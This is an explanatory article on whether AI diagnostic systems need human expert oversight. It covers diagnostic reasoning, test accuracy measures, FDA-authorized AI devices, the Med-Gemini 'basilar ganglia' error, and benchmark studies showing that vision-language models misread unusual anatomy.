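# Why AI diagnosis still needs a human expert: medical knowledge, clinical reasoning and oversight

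## How AI diagnosis works, and the argument for a human check

AI diagnosis is the use of artificial intelligence to diagnose patients or help clinicians diagnose them. Some systems look for one disease in one kind of image. Others take a written account of a patient and list diseases that could explain the case. In some tests these systems have been more accurate than doctors, yet most hospitals and clinics that use them have a clinician check the output before it affects anyone's care. People in the field call this having a human in the loop.

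One common argument for having a human check AI diagnoses is that doctors learn how the body is built and how it works, while the software only learns which patterns tend to go with which labels. On this view, the software therefore makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and someone who understands the body has to catch them. Whether this is right depends on what a diagnosis involves and what the software does.

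### The stages of a diagnosis

In *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), the US National Academies described a diagnosis as an explanation of a patient's health problem that informs decisions about care. Reaching a diagnosis takes clinical reasoning and information gathering.

A 62-year-old smoker has had a cough for three weeks and now has a fever. The doctor listens to his chest and hears crackling on the right side. The cough, fever, smoking and crackling are findings, meaning anything the patient reports, the doctor observes or a test shows. The doctor uses these findings to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain them. Pneumonia is probably first on this patient's list, with lung cancer and tuberculosis further down.

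The doctor then picks tests whose results could reorder the list. A chest X-ray shows a white patch in the right lung, but pneumonia and cancer can look the same on an X-ray. A blood test shows signs of infection, which moves pneumonia further up the list. The doctor eventually settles on a final diagnosis, meaning one firm enough to act on, and turns to management, which here means antibiotics and a second X-ray some weeks later. If the patch is still there, cancer would go back to the top of the list.

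The process can go wrong at any of these points. A doctor can miss the crackling, never think of tuberculosis, or skip the second X-ray. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* counts late diagnoses as errors along with wrong ones, and reports that most people will likely experience at least one such error in their lifetime. An AI system that does well at one stage may have no part in the others, so its success there doesn't by itself show that AI diagnoses better than doctors.

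### Four kinds of system

Diagnostic programs date back to the 1970s. Early ones such as MYCIN followed rules that programmers wrote from the medical knowledge of the day. *Meeting the Moment*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on the adoption of diagnostic AI, traces their decline partly to the difficulty of capturing how diseases and treatments relate in the body. Another problem was that the programs were separate from the hospital's main computer systems, so clinicians had to retype long lists of data. Current systems learn from examples instead, and they fall into roughly four kinds.

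A single-task image classifier takes in one type of image, such as a chest X-ray, and gives a score for each condition on a fixed list. Many also mark the suspicious spot. Developers typically build one by collecting images that doctors have labelled and adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its scores match the labels. The network can use any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, and doesn't have to represent the lung as an organ with lobes and a blood supply. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared a product with this kind of output, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The product detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and shows where they are. In the smoker's case, such a tool might find the patch, but it would have no information about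 the fever.

Single-task systems also exist outside imaging. Examples in *Meeting the Moment* include hospital software that searches patient records for early signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and an autism diagnosis aid that gives a yes-or-no answer based on two questionnaires and some videos of the child.

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Developers train it to predict the next word across a very large amount of writing, then tune it to answer questions and follow instructions. Given a write-up of the smoker's case, it can return a differential diagnosis, suggest tests and propose treatment, so in theory it covers every stage. But it relies on the write-up, so if the doctor didn't note the crackling, the model can't take it into account. The reasons it gives are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the answer.

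Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text together and answer in text. A user can supply the X-ray along with the history and ask what the patch is likely to be. VLMs can also draft the report that a radiologist would otherwise write from scratch. Harrison.ai has software that does this, and announced in a press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that the FDA had given the software a status that brings priority review but not permission to sell it.

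An agent is an LLM or VLM that runs in a loop. It starts with little information, perhaps only "cough for three weeks", and outputs a question for the patient or an order for a test. A person or another program adds the answer or test result to the model's input, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model outputs a final diagnosis. Researchers mostly run agents on simulated patients, with the results coming from a written case file. The task is harder than diagnosing from a finished write-up, because the person who wrote it has already decided which findings were worth collecting.

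### Sensitivity and specificity

Tests of these systems measure sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity runs on scans from 1,000 people, 20 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
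| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 18 out of 20, and specificity is 931 out of 980. The 2 sick people the classifier missed are false negatives, and the 49 healthy people it flagged are false positives. Only 18 of the 67 people flagged, or about 27%, are sick. Most diseases are uncommon, as Knowable Magazine points out in an article on AI in radiology, so a test for one is given to far more healthy people than sick ones and produces many false alarms. If 200 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the same classifier would flag 220 people, and 180 of them, or 82%, would be sick.

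Developers can trade off missed cases against false alarms. If they lower the score at which the classifier flags a patient, it will catch more people who are sick but also flag more who are healthy.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be very misleading. The classifier in the table is 94.9% accurate, but a program that always answered "no disease" would be 98% accurate while missing everyone who has the disease.

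All of these figures are averages, which can hide higher error rates in some kinds of cases. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. If that happens in one scan out of 20, and the tool is wrong on a little under 4% of the rest, its overall accuracy is still 95%. A radiologist who knows only the 95% figure has no reason to be more careful with a scan blurred by movement.

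### Where the tools are in use

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices it has authorized for sale in the United States. In early 2026 the list had about 1,400 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that it had 1,614 by September, including 1,230 in radiology (76%), 154 in cardiovascular medicine and 76 in neurology. *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) dates that total to a September 4 update. The latest decision in that update is from June 29, so the current number is presumably higher.

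The count is easy to overinterpret. The FDA compiles the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and it warns on its page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive. The list also covers more than diagnosis. MedTech Dive, which tracks it, mentions devices that speed up imaging as well as ones that triage CT scans or detect irregular heartbeats.

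Authorization also doesn't show that patients benefit. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every device on the list as of early December 2025. Three of the 1,357 had an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. For nearly all the devices, then, the public record has no evidence on whether patients end up better off. The devices may still work well, since a tool can find nodules reliably even if nobody has followed the patients afterwards.

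Almost every device on the list performs a single, narrow task. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI, which includes LLMs. This is hard to confirm from the list because manufacturers choose what to disclose. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that use LLMs and other foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. A single-task device can also use a foundation model. DeepHealth's chest X-ray tool, for example, uses one but only marks suspected abnormalities.

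The rules for generative devices are not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate them and warned that they may bring risks that older software does not. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments. Doctors and patients also put medical questions to general-purpose chatbots, which are not on the list because their makers do not sell them as medical devices.

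Most authorized tools assist a clinician. A few, such as IDx-DR, which checks for eye damage from diabetes, give a result without one.

### The argument

The case for a human check, in the form that rests on medical knowledge, runs as follows.

1. AI systems lack a dependable model of anatomy (how the body is built) and physiology (how it works).
2. This causes errors that ordinary accuracy scores do not reveal.
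3. The systems do not reliably flag those errors.
4. A human expert can catch them.
5. So an expert must check the output.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Max Little, a machine learning researcher, made an early case for human oversight in a 2019 essay for the health news outlet STAT. They were answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would outdo them within five years. Marcus and Little asked readers to imagine a hospital with a fixed X-ray machine and a portable one, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. A classifier can easily learn to detect which machine took an image and use that to predict illness. It could score well at this hospital and then fail at one that uses portable machines for everyone. A cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset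 but isn't medical evidence for it is called a shortcut. Marcus and Little thought that more data alone was unlikely to give a system an understanding of anatomy and physiology, and that deep learning should remain a tool under close human supervision until something better was developed.

The essay's main example is a hypothetical case about image classifiers. LLMs trained on huge amounts of medical writing came into wide use only later, so someone can accept the essay's reasoning for a 2019 X-ray classifier and reject it for a 2026 agent. Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs, since the number of radiologists is still growing, but according to Knowable Magazine he was right that software would come to match or exceed their performance.

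Researchers dispute every premise of this argument, including the claim that the systems lack a model of the body. An LLM can correctly describe the heart's blood supply and might still go wrong on a patient whose arteries have an unusual layout. Some researchers would call that a partial model and others no model. They also disagree about whether predicting well over enough varied cases requires a model.

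The claim about hidden errors is partly about what causes them. A wrong answer can come from a blurred scan, a mislabelled training image or a missing line in the notes, and none of these has much to do with physiology. Some errors are hidden only because of how testers report results. If testers gave a separate figure for scans in which the patient moved, readers could see the problem.

Kottler wants tools to report a confidence estimate with each answer instead of just a yes or no. These estimates can flag errors only if they track how often the tool is right and are lower in the cases where it is wrong.

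Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine an imaginary tool that finds 95% of the nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the nodules that the tool misses, because people and machines make different mistakes. The value of her check depends on how many she finds. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool misses 50. If her misses are unrelated to the tool's, she finds 45 of those 50. If the tool misses only nodules so faint that she misses them too, she finds none, and the check takes time without improving the result. She may also find fewer if she looks less carefully with the tool's answer in front of her than she would alone, and there is evidence that doctors often do.

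Someone who accepts all four premises can still question the word "must". A check is worth having only if the errors an expert catches outweigh the correct answers she wrongly overrules, and the premises don't establish whether she needs to see every case or only the riskiest ones. The conclusion can also be supported without the premise about anatomy and physiology, because there is a case for having an expert if a system makes hidden errors for any reason and she can catch them. To justify removing her, someone would therefore have to show that hidden errors had become rare, not only that the AI system has a good model of the body.

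## What it means for a diagnosis to rest on medical knowledge

The claim that AI systems lack a dependable model of the body is hard to test as stated, because "medical knowledge" can mean at least four things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Four meanings of medical knowledge

In the simplest sense, a diagnosis rests on medical knowledge if whoever makes it can recall correct facts when asked, such as that pneumonia often causes fever. Recall is probably necessary for diagnosis, but it isn't enough, because a textbook contains thousands of these facts and can't diagnose anyone.

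Visual grounding means finding and using the part of an image that is relevant to the question. If a system reports a patch in the smoker's right lung, it should do so because of the pixels that show the patch. It also has to get the side right. Radiologists view a chest X-ray as if they were facing the patient, so his right lung is on the left of the picture.

A causal model describes what produces what in the body, and lets someone work out the effect of a disease or treatment. Suppose the smoker had a cough but no fever, and was taking high-dose steroids. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an article for clinicians in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, uses a similar case. Steroids suppress fever, so a doctor can work out on the spot that his normal temperature is poor evidence against pneumonia. An LLM whose training text mostly pairs infection with fever might wrongly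 lower the probability of pneumonia. It could also get the case right if its training data had enough examples of infection without fever in people on steroids. One correct answer therefore can't show whether the LLM used a causal model or recall. Telling them apart requires a combination of facts that the training data did not cover.

Source grounding means tying a claim to a document or to the patient's record so that someone can check it. This can go wrong even with the right document. The Cleveland Clinic article describes an LLM that retrieves the correct treatment guideline but misjudges what "mild penicillin allergy" in the patient's record means for the choice of antibiotic. The record itself can also be wrong. In The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital group Providence, described a note that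 gave a patient's pathology result as negative for cancer when it was positive. An AI tool read the note and kept repeating the mistake, so its claims were false even though they had a source.

Accuracy is separate from all four. Marcus and Little's imagined classifier, which detects the portable X-ray machine, could be right most of the time at its own hospital without any medical knowledge. A doctor with excellent knowledge will get a diagnosis wrong if the laboratory swaps two blood samples.

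A fluent explanation is also weak evidence of knowledge. An LLM may not have reached its answer through the reasoning it gives, so a clear paragraph about steroids and fever shows only that it can recall the fact. In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) argue that researchers should study how medical LLMs reason, not only how often they are right. They found surprisingly few studies of this reasoning.

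Calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, doesn't require medical knowledge either. If 20 people in 1,000 have a disease, a program that gives everyone a 2% chance of having it is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish sick people from healthy ones.

### Near-textbook scores on a licensing exam

In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), Liu, Okuhara and colleagues tested four LLMs on Japan's medical licensing exam. The models were among the most advanced available in August 2025, but developers have since released stronger ones. The researchers used the 2019 and 2025 exams, leaving out seven questions from 2019 that were invalid or had images they couldn't get. They turned off web search and started a new chat for each question, except when questions were linked. The table shows the share of questions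 each model got right.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (793) | 97.2% | 96.3% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| General knowledge (300) | 96.3% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Clinical (493) | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.6% | 94.9% |
| Text only (590) | 97.6% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.1% |
| With an image (203) | 96.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Difficult (133) | 93.2% | 92.5% | 87.2% | 90.2% |

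Difficult questions are ones that fewer than 70% of medical students got right. All four models passed both exams comfortably. In the larger part of the 2025 exam, the pass mark was 221 out of 300 and students averaged about 230, according to a Japanese exam-preparation school. The models scored around 290.

In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and Grok-4 did slightly better on general knowledge questions than on clinical ones, while the other two models did slightly better on clinical questions. Liu and colleagues report accuracy of about 99% on general knowledge and conclude that the models are strongest there because they used the wrong totals for their combined figures. They divided by 293 general and 497 clinical questions, but the two exams had 300 and 493, which are the totals in the table.

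High exam scores can also come from memorized questions. Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, raise this concern about medical exams in general, because preparation materials are public and may be in the training data. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for the 2025 scores, because the Japanese government released those questions in April 2025, after the training data of all four models ended. Each model still got at least 96% of them right. New exam questions resemble old ones, so the models may have relied on familiar patterns, but they would still have needed the facts.

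The exam covers medicine as a whole, but a system that couldn't recall basic anatomy would be very unlikely to score this well. The claim that AI doesn't know anatomy is therefore false if it means that AI can't recall it.

The wrong answers reveal more about the other kinds of knowledge. A physician and a medical student reviewed them and sorted 78 into three groups. In 32, the model misread an image. In 31, it picked extra options alongside the correct one when the question called for a single answer, a failure to follow instructions that has little to do with medicine. In the other 15, it failed to pick the most urgent next step. On X-rays and CT scans, the main error was confusing left and right. Any introduction to radiology explains which side is which, so the models, which have excellent recall, seem to have failed at visual grounding.

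Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, describe a similar mistake from a test by Hong and colleagues, who gave five models the same head CT scan. The patient had had a stroke from a blocked artery, but one model reported bleeding, and on the wrong side of the brain. Confusing the two could be disastrous in a hospital, since drugs that dissolve a clot can make bleeding worse. But the test used only one scan, so it can't show how often models make this mistake.

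### The "basilar ganglia" report

In May 2024 Google announced Med-Gemini, a family of models adapted for medicine. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), one of the papers that introduced them, includes a report that one of the models generated from a head CT scan. The report lists an "old left basilar ganglia infarct", but the brain has no structure called the basilar ganglia.

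The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement. The basilar artery runs along the front of the brainstem and supplies it with blood. An infarct is tissue that has died because its blood supply failed, so an old infarct in the basal ganglia would be a sign of a past stroke. Doctors typically treat a problem in the basilar artery very differently from one in the basal ganglia, so confusing the two could matter.

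*Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, Google's blog post about the models (Corrado and Barral, 2024), presents this example as a success in which the model found an infarct that the radiologist had missed. The radiologist's original report doesn't mention an infarct. The model's report also contradicts itself, because its next sentence lists infarction among the things that the scan does not show. That could mean only new infarcts, but the sentence doesn't make the distinction.

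The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the term. Google didn't directly answer The Verge's question about why. Their failure to catch it casts some doubt on the premise that human experts catch AI errors, although a neurologist, Bryan Moore, eventually noticed this one and told Google. The company changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without saying so, and its employees told Moore that it was a typo. After he criticized the edit in public, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. The paper still had the error when The Verge published its article in August 2025.

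Google describes "basilar" as a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model learned from its training data, and maintains that the meaning of the report is unchanged. This explanation is plausible, because radiologists often dictate their reports and speech-recognition software makes mistakes. Basma, Lord and Jacks (2011), in *Error rates in breast imaging reports*, found that dictated reports were far more likely to contain a major error if software had transcribed them than if a person had. A model trained on reports containing "basilar ganglia" could easily learn the phrase. Google could support its explanation by publishing how often the phrase occurs in the training data, but the blog post gives no figure.

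Critics think Google is playing the error down. Shah called it "a big deal" even though only a couple of letters are wrong. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thought the model had more likely made the term up than misspelled it. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician, left open whether it was a typo and was more worried about how believable such a term sounds.

Google's explanation and the critics' complaint can both be right. If the model wrote "basilar ganglia" because the phrase was common in its training data, it was repeating a likely phrase, which is what critics say these systems do. But a radiologist can also sign a report containing that typo while knowing which part of the brain he means. A useful test would be to have the model mark the infarct on the scan. If it marked the basal ganglia, the mistake would be only in the wording. If it marked the brainstem, or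 a different place each time, the phrase would have no reliable connection to the image. The published example doesn't include this test, so it doesn't show whether the model had located anything.

Other results in the same paper are more worrying than the wrong word. A radiologist compared the model's reports on 92 head CT scans with the original reports. Only 17% of the model's reports were at least as good as the originals, and 53% would have led to the right care. Among the reports with the most serious errors, about half had missed something and the rest described things that were not there, such as bleeding around the brain. These figures are for a 2024 model that Google did not consider ready for clinical use.

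### Can a system that predicts words understand disease?

Some people think that better scores would make no difference, because the way an LLM learns prevents it from understanding pathophysiology (how disease disturbs the body's workings). In *The limits of large language models in clinical practice*, Rogoff and Ivashenka (2026) argue that LLMs predict language, do not know pathophysiology and do not think causally. Rogoff is a professor of entrepreneurship and Ivashenka a biotechnology investment specialist, but people with medical backgrounds have made the same claim. Toma and Yusupov, who work at a college of osteopathic medicine, write that LLMs approximate a differential diagnosis "without understanding underlying pathophysiology". In Science-Based Medicine's *New study on AI clinical decision making*, the Yale neurologist Steven Novella argues that LLMs cannot truly think and are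 better at taking tests than at handling a case that unfolds in stages.

The argument for this view is roughly that an LLM learns from text, and text shows which words occur together but doesn't contain the things they stand for. So however much the model reads about the basal ganglia, it learns only about the words.

The best-known version is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, summarized in Guerzhoy's *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024). Two people on land send each other messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps the line. It has never seen anything above the water, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to reply to one of the people without being noticed. Bender and Koller argue that harder questions would expose it. If the person asked how to build a coconut catapult, for example, the octopus would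 not know what a coconut was.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) accepts that an octopus that had read only those two people's messages couldn't cope with anything outside them, and that no language model could recognize a real bear from text alone. But the paper argues that a language model could in principle come to understand language much as a person does. An LLM has also read far more than two people's messages, including textbooks by people who have dissected brains.

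Philosophers also ask whether a model's words can refer to anything in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the words of some LLMs can, particularly models tuned with human feedback, and that a model needs neither images nor a body for this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that any such reference arises because people's dealings with real things leave traces in how they use words, which training can turn into stable relations inside the model. Even if this is right, it matters less for diagnosis than it may seem, because a model's term "basal ganglia" could refer to the real structure while everything the model wrote about a particular patient's basal ganglia was false.

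An experiment with the board game Othello also suggests that a system trained on sequences can learn about more than sequences. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) recounts how OthelloGPT, a model trained on lists of legal moves, developed an internal representation of the board without ever receiving a picture of it. Representing the board apparently made the moves easier to predict. LLMs could learn from medical text in a similar way, because a system that represented how the heart pumps would be better at predicting the next words in a cardiology textbook. So the way LLMs learn doesn't prove that they have no model of the body. But the experiment doesn't show that they have one, because the body is far more complicated than a game with 64 squares and a few fixed rules.

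In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) set a higher standard by distinguishing capability from intelligence, which they define as using a few basic ideas to explain a great many things. A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt to a new kind of problem. In medicine, one basic idea is that pressure builds up behind a blockage. It explains why a stone below the kidney makes the kidney swell and why a gallstone in the bile duct can turn someone yellow. A student who understands this idea can make a good guess about a blockage she has never read about. Krakauer and colleagues regard this kind of intelligence as unproven in LLMs.

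The usual reply is that we should judge understanding by performance on new cases, as medical schools do with their students. In one study reported by JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, OpenAI's o1-preview outperformed physicians on several common clinical reasoning tasks. Novella would probably not be persuaded, since part of his point is that LLMs are not sentient. But a system could reliably work out what steroids do to a fever without being sentient.

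Test performance can show whether a diagnosis rests on medical knowledge only if familiar patterns and a working model of the body would lead to different answers. One approach is to change something that shouldn't matter. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a test by Bedi and colleagues in which some models' scores fell from 80% to 42% after minor changes to the questions. The Verge reports that Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, gave MedGemma, a later Google model, an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. The model found the problem when her question included the patient's age and sex, but described the same image as normal when she left them out. Results like these suggest that the systems tested lack a dependable model of the body. Doctors can also make mistakes when someone rewords a question,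 so a fair test would give them the same changes.

The opposite approach is to alter one fact that should change the diagnosis, such as adding steroids to the smoker's case, and check whether the diagnosis shifts in the right direction and by a sensible amount. Researchers have also tested models on unusual anatomy and on cause and effect, where a memorized description of the typical patient can lead to the wrong answer.

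Researchers can also look inside a model, as they did with OthelloGPT. If they found a representation of blood flowing through the heart, and altering it changed the model's answers about many heart diseases in the way physiology predicts, it would be hard to argue that the model had learned only about words. If they instead found a separate set of associations for each disease, that would support Krakauer and colleagues and give doctors a reason to expect the model to make mistakes with patients who don't match any of them.

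## Anatomy: when the body differs from the textbook

Unusual anatomy is a good test of whether an AI system bases its answers on the patient's image. A system that only reports what the textbook describes will be wrong about these patients, even though it will be right about most others.

One example is the horseshoe kidney, in which the lower ends of the two kidneys have fused to form a single U-shaped organ. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1 person in 500 has one. A clinician can easily see the fusion on a clear scan, but an AI system can miss it if it is biased strongly enough towards finding two separate kidneys.

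### How an expectation can override a clear image

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine an expectation with new evidence. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds that the kidneys are fused are 1 to 499. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely this image would be if the kidneys were fused than if they were separate. Suppose the scan clearly shows tissue joining the kidneys, and this image is 10,000 times more likely if they are fused. The odds become 10,000 to 499, or about 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%.

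If a model instead treats the same image as only 50 times more likely if the kidneys are fused, the odds of fusion become 50 to 499, a probability of about 9%, and the model reports two kidneys. Its starting probability was right, and the image raised the probability of fusion, but not enough. Any likelihood ratio below 499 would leave two kidneys as the more likely answer. The 10,000 and the 50 are invented numbers that illustrate the mechanism.

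A model could also read the image correctly but start with too strong an expectation of two separate kidneys. If it treated fusion as a one-in-a-million condition, the full factor of 10,000 would raise the probability to only about 1%. Either mistake leads the model to report two kidneys, so the report alone can't show which one it made.

Expecting textbook anatomy is useful. If a scan is too blurred to tell, two separate kidneys is the sensible guess. The expectation also helps a model score well on ordinary accuracy tests, since a model that missed every horseshoe kidney would still be right about 499 patients in 500.

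### A test with 100 unusual bodies

To find out whether real models make this mistake, Mayer and colleagues collected 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. AdversarialAnatomyBench includes X-rays, ultrasound images, photographs, and CT and MRI scans, and covers 20 parts of the body. Each image of a rare variant is paired with a typical one, and models are asked the same question about both.

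The 34 questions require very little medical knowledge. One asks which side of the patient's body the tip of the heart is on, and others ask how many fingers or kidneys there are. A model that ignored the images and always gave the textbook answer would do very well on the half showing typical anatomy and get the other half wrong.

Mayer and colleagues gave the questions to 25 VLMs and to three medical students with little radiology experience. The table shows the students' average results and those of selected models. The last column shows the share of unusual images for which the answer matched typical anatomy.

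| | Correct, typical images | Correct, unusual images | Textbook answer, unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

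Across all 25 models, average accuracy fell from 71% on typical images to 28% on unusual ones. GPT-5 had the best score on unusual images, but it scored zero on 16 of the 34 variants. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost matched the students on typical images but was right on only a quarter of the unusual ones. A good score on patients with typical anatomy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on other patients.

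Most of the errors were textbook answers, as a strong expectation of normal anatomy would produce. GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the unusual images and gave the textbook answer on 49%, so nearly nine in ten of its errors were of this kind. When the kidneys were fused, the models reported two separate kidneys 96% of the time. They counted two ureters (the tubes from the kidneys to the bladder) in 84% of cases where the patient had an extra one, and five fingers in 74% of cases where there were more. The students' mistakes also tended to match the textbook, but they made far fewer mistakes than the models.

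The students did well even though none of them was an expert, which gives some support to the premise that a human can catch these errors. But they knew from each question where to look. A radiologist searching a scan for a tumour has no such prompt and might not check how many kidneys the patient has.

### Bigger models, warnings and extra reasoning

Larger models did not close the accuracy gap between typical and unusual images. Mayer and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen3-VL, the largest of which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 71% to 78% on typical images but only from 25.0% to 25.9% on unusual ones.

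They also added a warning to the prompt that the image might show rare or non-standard anatomy. Seven of the eight models they tried this on improved by 4 to 14 percentage points, and the eighth got worse by 6. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. GPT-5 scored 42.9% on unusual images at its low reasoning setting, 43.9% at medium and 43.0% at high.

The models also rarely answered "Unsure" when given the option. They chose it for 2.5% of unusual images on average and 3.1% of typical ones, so they were no more likely to choose it for the images they usually got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick never chose it. On these questions, then, these models did not reliably flag their own errors.

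Simply asking the models whether an image showed anything atypical also failed, because most of them flagged most images, whether the anatomy was typical or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at explaining its flags, but it identified the actual variant in only about a third of the unusual images it flagged.

One change to the prompt did have a large effect. Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, named the answer this would imply, and asked for a different answer only if the image clearly supported one. The suggested answer was correct for atypical images, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95%, and wrong for typical images, where its accuracy fell from 80% to 42%. This isn't a remedy, because whoever writes the prompt must already know the answer. The drop in accuracy does suggest that a mistaken line in a referral note could lead a model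 to misread a clear scan. People also defer to confident hints, and the students didn't take this version of the test, so it's hard to say how much worse the models are.

Miscounting kidneys doesn't always lead to bad care. In a smaller experiment with 70 of the images, Mayer and colleagues asked three models to choose between two clinical decisions, such as a routine scan or a referral for genetic counselling. GPT-5 chose correctly for 88.6% of the unusual cases but only 22.9% of the typical ones. The models mostly picked the more cautious option whatever the image showed, which happened to be right for unusual anatomy. In a hospital, this would lead to many unnecessary referrals. Mayer and colleagues regard this result as preliminary because the answers depended heavily on the wording of the options.

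All but two of the 25 models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) covers eight sets of medical questions, four of them with images, but none of the eight is designed around unusual anatomy. Newer models may do much better on Mayer and colleagues' questions, and a rerun would be easy because the images and code are public.

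### Not knowing what to look for, or not finding it

A model can misread a scan because it doesn't know what to look for, or because it knows and fails to find it in the image. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, designed a study to isolate failures to find things. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a VLM.)

The researchers gathered 13,962 medical images from more than 40 public datasets, each with a box around an organ or an area of disease. They wrote about 28,000 questions that depend on what is inside the box but need little medical knowledge, such as whether the image contains a kidney or whether the kidney is enlarged. Three doctors helped design and check the questions. Reviewers scored each question from 1 to 5 on clinical relevance, on how closely it referred to the boxed area, and on how little medical reasoning it required.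 The team discarded any question with a score below 3.

The researchers then measured attention, the weight a model gives each patch of the image while producing its answer. They compared the attention inside the box with the average for a box of that size, and checked how evenly the attention covered the area. They repeated this with everyday photographs. All eight medical models they tested concentrated less on the correct area in medical images than in photographs. The same models could find ordinary objects, so they weren't simply bad at locating things.

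Attention is indirect evidence, because a model can give a region a lot of weight and still misread it. In a further, more convincing experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues selected 20 of a model's many attention heads, components that each weigh the image separately. They chose the heads whose attention best matched the marked objects in everyday photographs. For each medical question, they used these heads to choose the relevant parts of the scan, and at one layer they stopped the model from using the rest of the scan when processing the question. This required no retraining and added no medical knowledge.

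The change raised the average accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, an open medical model, from 65.3% to 68.4% on four sets of medical image questions. The largest gain was on questions about tissue slides, from 60.7% to 67.6%. A larger version of the model improved from 67.0% to 70.7%. If the models had only lacked medical knowledge, hiding part of the image shouldn't have helped, so at least some of their errors came from using the wrong part of it. But almost a third of the answers were still wrong. Liu, Yu and colleagues didn't measure how many errors came from missing knowledge, so the study doesn't show which problem is bigger.

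Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the errors in AdversarialAnatomyBench, because a question such as "how many kidneys?" already specifies what to look for. Mayer and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around each structure instead of giving a number. The model drew the right number of boxes for 83.7% of typical images and 9.9% of unusual ones. For most of the unusual images, it drew the number that would be correct for typical anatomy. The expectation of typical anatomy therefore affected where the model located organs as well as what it wrote about them.

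### Left, right and relative position

Mistakes about position can be as serious as mistakes about number, and have led to operations on the wrong side of the body. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked four models yes-or-no questions about CT slices of the abdomen, such as whether the left kidney was below the stomach. They randomly rotated or flipped the slices so that knowing the usual layout of the body wouldn't help. All four scored about 50%, as guessing would.

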